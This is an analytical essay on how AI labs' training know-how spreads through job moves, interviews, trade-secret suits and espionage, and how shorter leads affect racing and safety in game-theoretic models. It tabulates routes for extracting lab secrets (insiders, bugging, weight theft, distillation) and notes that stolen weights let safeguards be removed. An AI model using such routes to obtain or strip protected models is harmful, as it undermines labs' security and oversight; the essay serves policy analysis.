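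If the same holds for AI, a lab entering a new field gains more from a hire than a leader does from hiring out of another leader that does similar work. Meta, for example, would learn more from an OpenAI researcher than Anthropic would, provided that Meta was willing to drop its own methods. That may be hard, because a large team that has spent years on its own approach has reasons to resist a newcomer's.

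Patents are an imperfect guide to AI labs, however, because labs seldom patent training recipes and try to keep the best ones secret. A patent is public, so a citation shows that the new employer used something it could have read anyway. The patent studies therefore miss the knowledge that matters most here. They probably understate the role of people in spreading it, because an unpublished secret can hardly reach another company any other way.

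Know-how can also flow back to a former employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor companies that had lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired them. The obvious explanation is that former colleagues stay in touch. A lab that loses a researcher may therefore gain a friendly contact at a competitor. Some researchers also return with experience of another lab, as Lilian Weng did to OpenAI.

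### How long a secret lasts

Know-how spreads faster when more people have it. Suppose *n* people know a secret and each has a yearly chance *d* of leaving for a rival. They make *nd* such moves a year on average, so the expected wait for the first one is 1/(*nd*) years. If *d* is 10%, the expected wait is about ten weeks when 50 people know the secret and two years when five do.

| People who know the secret | Expected wait until one joins a rival | Chance that one does so within six months | Expected time until all seven labs know |
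|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 22% | 8.4 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 63% | 2.1 years |
| 50 | 10 weeks | 92% | 10 months |

The last column assumes that everyone who leaves joins one of the six other labs at random, and that as many people there immediately learn the secret as knew it at the first lab. People who leave the new lab can then spread it further, so if 50 people at the first lab know the secret, it takes only about four times as long to reach all seven labs as to reach the second.

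The arithmetic also assumes that people leave independently of one another, that their chance of leaving stays the same all year, that everyone who leaves tells the secret to a new employer that can use it, and that nobody publishes or steals it first. None of these assumptions is quite true. Colleagues often leave together, and if the 50 people form ten groups of five that each leave together, the expected wait rises from ten weeks to a year. If people leave independently but only one leaver in four passes on anything useful, the expected wait is about 40 weeks.

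A rate of 10% is probably too high for ordinary staff, because SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic implies that about 11% of its staff left each year, and some of them surely went to start-ups or universities rather than to a rival lab. But competitors look for the people who know most. *Markets for Inventors* reports that the quality of an IBM inventor's work helped to predict whether they would move. An employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr that his employer had listed a competitor's ten most important people and approached all of them. He said it encouraged those who did not want to join to start their own companies, and offered to find them investors. If such approaches raise each person's yearly chance of leaving to 40%, a secret that five people know lasts six months instead of two years.

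If each person is equally likely to leave, a secret shared by five people should last about ten times as long as one shared by 50. If a few hundred people set the pace of frontier AI, and only a handful at each lab know its most important secrets, those secrets are easier to keep than they would be in a field where thousands of people do the work.

However, a small team loses more with each departure. When five equally good people supply the judgement behind a project, one who leaves takes a fifth of it, while one of 50 takes a fiftieth. On average both teams lose a tenth of their judgement each year, because the small team has a tenth as many departures but loses ten times as much with each. But the small team may lose nobody for two years and then lose someone it can't do without.

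Keeping a secret by paying people to stay is also cheaper when few people know it. Pakes and Nitzan, in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of 'Rival'*, worked out how a company should employ a scientist who might take what she learns to a competitor. In the simplest case, she leaves only if the competitor gains more from her knowledge than her employer loses, because otherwise her employer can outbid it. Suppose lab A would lose $60 million if lab B learned a recipe, and lab B would gain $30 million. If one researcher knows the recipe, lab A can offer her slightly more than $30 million to stay, which leaves both better off than if she left. If 50 researchers know it, lab B needs only one of them, but lab A has to keep them all, which would cost about $1.5 billion, far more than the $60 million it would lose by letting the recipe go.

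A lab could therefore try to share what it learns with fewer people. But its own researchers would then waste experiments on ideas that a colleague has already seen fail, as lab B did before the newcomer arrived.

### Moves between Chinese labs

The most detailed accounts of recipes moving between companies come from China. Besides Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance, 华尔街见闻 names Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5V models at the start-up Zhipu. In 2026 he joined Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and the technical report on its K3 model lists him as an author. An industry insider told 36Kr that his main contribution was to the later stage of training in which a model learns to write software as an agent, and that this was Zhipu's strength.

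The case suggests that a recipe moved, but does not prove it. Moonshot had presented an earlier model, Kimi K2, as a model for agents in July 2025, so it had previous work to build on. As with Zhou Chang at ByteDance, the gain may have come from a recipe or from Cheng's own judgement.

ByteDance's losses to Tencent look more like the transfer of a whole way of working. About 30 people left its Seed team for Tencent. Besides Feng Jiashi, they included Xiao Xuefeng, who had run Seed's platform for visual AI, and Zhang Chi, an infrastructure specialist. ChinaTechNews adds that a smaller group went to Alibaba to strengthen its reinforcement learning and training infrastructure. Someone at a large model company that 36Kr does not name described using ByteDance's data operation as a template and hiring from it post by post, at double the pay. This is a sensible way to hire if David Luan is right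 that a lab's skill lies in its processes, because it takes several people to run a process that one person can describe.

If only one in ten of the thirty people who joined Tencent in a year knew a particular recipe, it would have reached Tencent after about four months on average. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says that Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept their staff far better. If so, Moonshot learns from people like Cheng while few of its own people leave to teach others.

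Know-how can also escape in job interviews, before anybody changes jobs. 36Kr claims that interviews are the most frequent source of leaks but gives no count or named case, so this is an impression. There is still good reason to believe that interviews matter. Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. A job candidate faces the same problem. She has to show what she knows to get an offer, and the lab keeps whatever she shows even if it turns her down. If researchers talk freely and interview with three rivals for every job they take, the 50-person secret lasts about three and a half weeks instead of ten.

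### The wider market for AI workers

A few named moves can't show whether talent is gathering at the top or spreading out. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million job records in 58 countries to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and a move as an AI move if the person was leaving such a job.

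They found that AI hiring became much more concentrated. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of all AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers the share stayed near 83%, so the gap narrowed but AI hiring remained less concentrated than ordinary hiring. However, past hiring gave companies a bigger advantage in attracting AI workers than in attracting other workers. An American company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracted slightly more than twice as many new ones, while for other workers the ratio was slightly less than two. In Southeast Asia the ratio for AI workers was about 2.4.

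The companies at the centre of AI hiring also changed more often than those at the centre of other hiring. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from other high-scoring companies. In an average year, 72.6% of the top tenth of American companies in AI hiring stayed in the top tenth, compared with 90.5% in other hiring. The figures were 66.9% and 91.0% for Europe, and 32.0% and 79.8% for Southeast Asia. If the American rates held and no company that dropped out returned, 20% of the original AI leaders would still be in the top tenth after five years, compared with 61% in other hiring. Some of the difference may be noise, because far fewer people hold AI jobs and a few moves can change a small company's rank.

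This looks like a market in which outsiders can reach the front by hiring, and share prices seem to fit that view. Companies whose rank rose sharply were worth about 10% more in the following years than similar companies whose rank had not. The newcomers may have brought valuable know-how, but a company with good prospects attracts both investors and staff, and would rise in value even if the new staff taught it nothing. The companies whose rank rose did not clearly earn more afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the transfer of knowledge directly, and suggest linking workers' earlier experience to later patents and products.

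The data are also a poor guide to the few hundred frontier researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly traded at the time, and the study does not cover the Chinese market. Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies. Most of the people in the study probably applied AI to retail, cars and banking, so a shortage of people who can lead a frontier training run would hardly show up in it.

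### Non-competes and paid leave

The most direct way for employers to try to slow this movement is a non-compete agreement, in which staff promise not to join a competitor for a certain time after they leave. Such agreements are unenforceable in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The state has refused since 1872 to enforce contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states.

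British courts, by contrast, enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. Chinese law also allows non-competes, for up to two years, for senior and technical staff who know secrets, if the former employer compensates them monthly. Such clauses did not stop about 30 people from moving from ByteDance to Tencent in a single year.

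In the example of the 50-person secret, a year of paid leave for everyone who goes to a rival would raise the expected wait from ten weeks to about fourteen months. For the five-person secret, the wait would rise from two years to three. Paid leave therefore helps most where many people know the secret. It also costs less than persuading everyone to stay. Five of the 50 leave each year, and at Epoch AI's figure of about $1 million for an ordinary frontier researcher, paying them to stay at home costs about $5 million. Everyone else loses a year of frontier research from five capable people.

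### Trade secret suits

Where non-competes are void, the old employer can still sue over stolen secrets. American federal law protects information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not have it. But the law does not let a court stop someone from taking a job, and a court can restrict what a person does in that job only on evidence of a threatened theft, not merely because of what the person knows. This makes the law much less effective when researchers carry knowledge in their memory than when they copy files.

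xAI found out how much proof it would need. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information with them, including source code for its chatbot Grok. Part of the case concerned Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time, and this time for good. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that Li revealed its secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to take them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* summarises the wider failure: xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its information.

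The ruling means only that xAI could not connect what its former employees knew, or even what they had taken, to anything OpenAI had done. Know-how may still have leaked. The connection is hard to prove for a training recipe because the evidence lies inside the competitor's own training runs, and a plaintiff has to make a plausible case before a court will let it look there.

Apple has got further with the suit it filed on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that they used its secrets to develop hardware and drew more inside knowledge out of Apple employees in job interviews, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports. Interviewers allegedly used Apple's internal codenames to get candidates talking, according to Axios. In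 August, Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

In October the judge gave Apple early access to some of OpenAI's records and allowed it to question several people under oath. OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed information and to let experts copy the devices of 14 employees (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). On 27 November OpenAI countersued. It says that a man who worked there for six months and then returned to Apple took documents about an unreleased device, and that he may have joined OpenAI to steal them. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts and then uses this to "trap" those who leave (The Straits Times, *OpenAI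 countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027 (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026).

The two companies' dispute is about hardware, which probably helps Apple. Drawings, parts lists and the names of suppliers are in files, and an investigator can find out who copied a file and when. These secrets also keep their value for years, because a phone takes a long time to design. A trial a year after the complaint can still protect them, but it may come too late to protect a training recipe.

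A lawsuit can discourage researchers from changing employers or sharing what they know, even if it fails. Few researchers want strangers to copy their phones, and a new employer may tell recruits to keep quiet about their last job to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. But by OpenAI's count, 400 people have moved there from Apple, which suggests that the deterrent has limits.

### What does not travel

Know-how loses value over time, so a secret known to few people is more likely to expire before a rival can hire one of them. If a recipe is worth having for six months, a rival has a 92% chance of hiring someone who knows it within that time when 50 people do, but only a 22% chance when five do. In both cases, if departing staff had to take a year of paid leave before joining a rival, the recipe would be worthless by the time they arrived. The knowledge that an approach failed may age differently.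 Labs sometimes return to an old idea once they have more chips or better data, and a newcomer who says "we tried that" can then discourage them from trying something that might now work.

Some know-how is useless without the code and colleagues a researcher leaves behind. She may know that her old lab trained a model in a certain way but not know how to write the software that made it possible, because another team wrote it. She cannot legally take the code, and her new colleagues may need months to write their own. She may need her old team just as much as the code, which is one reason labs hire whole groups.

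How much a recruit's know-how helps also depends on how many chips the new employer has. Settings that work on ten thousand chips may not suit a run on one thousand, and a company with one thousand can't repeat the larger run. Job moves therefore spread pretraining recipes mainly among companies that already have enough chips to use them, of which China has about a dozen. For smaller companies, published papers and models that anyone can download may well be more useful than a famous recruit.

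## What shorter leads do to speed and caution

When a researcher takes a recipe to a competitor, her old employer loses some of its lead. This could calm the race, because labs have little reason to rush for a discovery that rivals will soon share. It could also make the race more dangerous. A lab that is barely ahead may feel unable to stop for a month of safety tests, and a lab that is barely behind may skip its own tests in the hope of taking the lead. Both arguments could be right, because the first is about how fast labs work and the second is about how careful they are.

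### What a leaky discovery is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three equally strong labs racing for a commercial prize, where going faster raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Gan works out how much of its computing power each lab would spend on making its models more capable. A lab that speeds up finishes earlier and takes some of its rivals' chances of winning, but it bears only a third of the risk it adds. Each lab therefore goes faster than it would if the three decided together.

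Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research. The labs go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, not findings, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs could bind themselves to a common pace, they would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on it. The transition would then take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

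The labs would choose the same slow pace without an agreement if each published all its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would improve its chances by hurrying. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so each would take all of the added risk into account.

Know-how that spreads through job moves arrives later than that. Gan points out that a lab that delays publication has a head start for the length of the delay, which brings back part of the contest. Research that labs keep private has a similar effect. Gan does not model poaching, but he does calculate what happens if a head start counts for half as much. Research falls from 50% to 8% of computing power, the journey takes 29 months, and the risk is 49%. This is roughly what would happen if labs lost half of every head start to leaks before the finish, though it leaves out how the leaks help rivals.

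Leaks slow a lab down only if it expects its next discovery to leak. Leaks of past discoveries that only let rivals catch up give every lab slightly more reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and by his formula, each month it saves raises its expected payoff by about 2.1%. If the rivals hire some of its staff and catch up, each month saved raises each lab's expected payoff by 2.5%.

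Leaks can also keep a lab in the race when it would otherwise have dropped out. In Gan's model, labs would use 11% of their computing power for research when two are racing, 50% when three are, and 95%, the model's maximum, when four are. If leaks halved the value of a head start but also brought more labs into a two-lab race, then by Gan's formulas three labs would go slightly slower than the original two, and four would go slightly faster.

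Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Gan's own result is less firm because it assumes that labs share a fixed total of danger. If each additional lab brings its own danger instead, labs need not race harder as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

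### Why a close rival makes a leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution instead of speed. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, counts talent as part of a firm's capability, so a researcher who changes jobs can change the gap between teams.

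How much the teams dislike losing to each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To get in front, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success worth half as much to it, which is equivalent to a 30% chance of its own success. The follower therefore gains nothing by competing. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would cut its own safety enough to get in front.

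Now suppose a rival poaches the leader's recipe and the lead shrinks to 0.2. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. With an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 70% to 80%.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table shows this risk for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to the maximum.

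| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2 | Maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing take the fewest risks, because they cannot react to a close rival. (The order of the other two cases can reverse when enmity is low.) A researcher who changes jobs may therefore do harm in two ways, by narrowing the gap and by telling her new employer how narrow it is.

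However, the model is a one-off contest in which each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival's choice or agree to slow down. Teams also do not choose how hard to work, so the model cannot show whether labs would work faster.

### How long a leader can stop

Much safety work takes time, so a lab that wants to be careful may have to pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the usual objection that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. It adds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

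In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab slows to the common pace on its own, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the model is right, "no safer" is too strong, though the reduction is only about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would achieve.

A leader can also stop for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down. Gan again takes his figures from the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. For the model to fit those figures, 81% of the follower's progress at the start must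 come from learning from the leader. If the leader spends the 12 months on safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%.

In the simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, doubling the rate at which know-how spreads cuts the time the leader can stop from 12 months to about eight. If the leader carries on at its old speed for a while before stopping, the faster spread halves the gap, and the leader can stop for only six months.

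An agreement to stop together also needs time, because if one country secretly carries on, the other must find out and restart before it falls behind. More frequent inspections can make up for a shorter warning, but they cost more. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth the cost of inspections only if a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. If it would need only six, the two countries would do better not to sign.

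### What the follower does when it catches up

The follower might also stop once it has caught up. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

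The firms in the model can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while safety research can handle the best AI. When it can't, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is large, racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does. In between, either racing or going slowly can last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

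In this model, a small lead makes the leader more willing to pause. When the leader pauses, the follower catches up, and then both continue at the safe pace. If the follower is close, the leader gives up little, and the joint slowdown soon begins. A leader that is far ahead would sacrifice more profit, so widening the gap never persuades a racing leader to pause. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite result, in a model where a follower that gets in front takes the prize. The two models differ on whether a leader can trust its closest rival to slow down too.

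That trust depends on how soon each firm can see what the other is doing. Labs usually develop models internally for some time before they release them. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and each firm sees its rival's progress six months late. A firm that cheats by running at full speed can then gain three months of full-speed progress before the other reacts, and keep that lead afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing can last only if this delay is below a certain limit. When the danger is small, pacing fails however short the delay is, and when the danger is large, pacing can last even with a long delay.

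They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the organisation METR, could shorten the delay. People who change jobs can do the same informally. Only five people may know a recipe, but hundreds would notice if their lab broke a promise to slow down. If 200 people know about the breach and a tenth of them leave for rivals each year, the first reaches a rival in less than three weeks on average. Knowledge about rivals makes a one-off contest more dangerous, but it can sustain an agreement when each side can respond.

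### A race between strangers

There is little evidence on how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

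A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

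The effect of falling behind was weaker, and the paper's title overstates the evidence. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which would reduce a 50% chance to 43%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were instead nearly a fifth higher for each step ahead.

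The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless, because only a player who won or tied could lose everything, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would hurt the losing lab too. The players were strangers competing for small sums over about nine rounds, with no safety staff, regulators or reputation to consider. The experiment is weak evidence about labs, and it gives more support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors than to the idea that a short lead causes it. If labs do copy each other's carelessness, a recruit who reports that her old lab skips safety tests could do more harm than one who shares its technical methods.

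### Job moves compared with full publication

Publication slows the labs in Gan's race because every finding reaches all of them at once. Findings that spread through job moves reach rivals later, and some don't reach them before the race ends. If a tenth of the people who know a secret leave for rivals each year, a secret known to five people has a 47% chance of lasting the race's 18 months. The prospect of leaks therefore gives a lab little reason to slow down if only a handful of its staff know its most important secrets.

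Job moves also spread know-how unevenly. A lab that hires from others but keeps its own staff, as Moonshot reportedly does, has as much to gain from its next discovery as it would if know-how never leaked. Only the labs that lose people have less reason to hurry, and those may be the more cautious labs.

Recipes mostly go to rich competitors with enough chips to use them, so they may close the gap between the first lab and the second while smaller labs stay as far behind as before. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two determines how careful the leader can be.

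In all these models, a leader with a shorter lead has less time to stop on its own if the followers keep going. The models don't determine whether labs also work faster, which depends on how soon they expect their discoveries to leak and how many competitors the leaks keep in the race. A short lead also doesn't always make the leader less careful, because the leader loses less by stopping if its rival is willing to stop once it catches up.

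### When judgement moves

When a researcher with good judgement changes labs, her new lab gains that judgement and her old lab loses it, so the gap between them changes by twice its value. Suppose the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* is 0.3 ahead and the enmity is 1, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If the follower copies a recipe worth 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If the follower instead hires a researcher from the leader whose judgement is worth 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader hires such a researcher from the follower, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%.

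Researchers with good judgement may well move towards the leading labs more often than away from them, as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper seem to have done when they left Google.

However, weakening a follower in this way gives the leader little extra time. In the steady-speed version of Gan's catch-up model, a follower that loses a tenth of its own research speed needs only about three weeks longer to catch a leader that has stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning what the leader already knows. The leader may not use even those weeks to be careful. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, the further ahead the leader is, the more profit it would lose by letting the follower catch up.

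## Espionage when the knowledge is in people's heads

A follower can also catch up with the leading lab by stealing from it. A spy can copy a training recipe, and the lab may never notice, because nothing is missing. But he can't copy a researcher's judgement, because even if he read every file on her computer, he would learn which experiments she ran and how they turned out, but not which ones she would choose next.

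A state can gain a lot by spying on the few hundred researchers if they matter because of the methods they know. But if their judgement is what matters, the state needs the researchers themselves, so it has to recruit them, coerce them or, if they already live in the country, keep them from leaving.

Coercion works much better for getting recipes from researchers than for using their judgement. Someone who threatens a researcher's family can demand a recipe and test whether it works. But he can't easily tell whether she is choosing good experiments, because most new ideas fail even when a gifted researcher is doing her best. Recruitment avoids this problem, and a state can usually recruit her legally by offering her a job.

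Theft can still be worthwhile when judgement sets the pace, if the race is short. Suppose a follower is six months behind and advances at 70% of the leader's speed. If it steals everything the leader knows, it draws level, but its speed stays the same, so 20 months later it is six months behind again. If it instead recruits people who raise its speed to 85%, it will be nine months behind after those 20 months. Recruiting becomes the better choice only after 40 months. Theft therefore works better in an 18-month race like the one in Gan's scenario, and a spy who delivered everything every six months would keep the follower within two months of the leader throughout.

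### Four routes into a lab

| Route | What it yields | What it leaves out | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting an insider | Recipes, plans, failed experiments and explanations of them | Judgement, unless the insider also changes employer | Someone with access, who need not be a researcher |
| Listening to conversations | Plans, priorities and the main results | Code and exact settings | Nobody's, though the right people must be talking |
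| Stealing model weights | The finished model | How the lab made it, and how to make the next one | No researcher's |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the finished model's abilities | The recipe, and whatever the answers don't reveal | No researcher's |

An insider is the most useful of these sources because he can answer questions. Someone with a thousand stolen pages may not know which ten matter, and an insider can point to them. He can also explain some of the tacit knowledge that was never written down.

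Conversations are less precise, but *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) argues that overhearing one among a lab's leaders could spare a competitor years of work and billions in costs. That estimate is probably too high for most conversations. The lab that has ten ideas for stabilising its training runs, only one of which works, would save 4.5 experiments on average from a remark that revealed the right one. At 20 million yuan per experiment, that is about $13 million, so the lab would need about 80 such remarks to save a billion dollars. Learning about a strategic decision could be worth more, for example if a rival found out that the leading lab had abandoned a whole line of research.

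The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards. Weights result from both the researchers' work and the lab's computing power, so they are worth stealing whichever of the two sets the pace. But a stolen copy quickly falls behind newer models. If progress continued at the rate of the six months to November 2026, a copy of the best model would be 14 points below the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months after the theft.

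A company can train on a rival's outputs without a break-in, a method often called distillation. It sends the rival's model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model gives an idea of the gain, though DeepSeek was copying its own model. A smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained by trial and error.

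In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, and it doesn't show how much the three companies gained. Vetting researchers doesn't stop this kind of copying. Labs can block suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but they can't hide its answers from paying customers.

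### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder attached to the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments.

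Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put the recorder there around 28 September, which would have given it about two days to record. He had no authority to enter the room, but cameras showed him near it on several dates. On 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

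He is charged only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and their complaint doesn't allege spying either, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Officials went much further when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed why America had to win the global race for "super intelligence", and the head of the FBI spoke of counterintelligence.

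During the argument over bail, prosecutors pointed to a possible foreign sponsor. They said an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan and was recruiting him for a job on a planned Saudi AI initiative. In May the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)). He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

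Prosecutors added that the Saudi government had first paid for tickets for the engineer's wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them another flight. The defence replied that this man is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports. If the prosecutors are right, the Saudis wanted to hire the engineer, but that doesn't prove they asked him to record anyone.

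In October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail because the Saudi links worried him. He was especially concerned that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any bail he set, which he compared to a blank cheque. But on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

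The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026)). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data (Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026)).

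Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team, and nobody has described him as one of the people who set the pace of research. But if the allegations are true, he only had to get a recorder into a room where better-informed people talked. A lab that vetted only its star researchers would miss someone in his position.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, was found guilty of economic espionage. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. Around the same time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he then founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former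 Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

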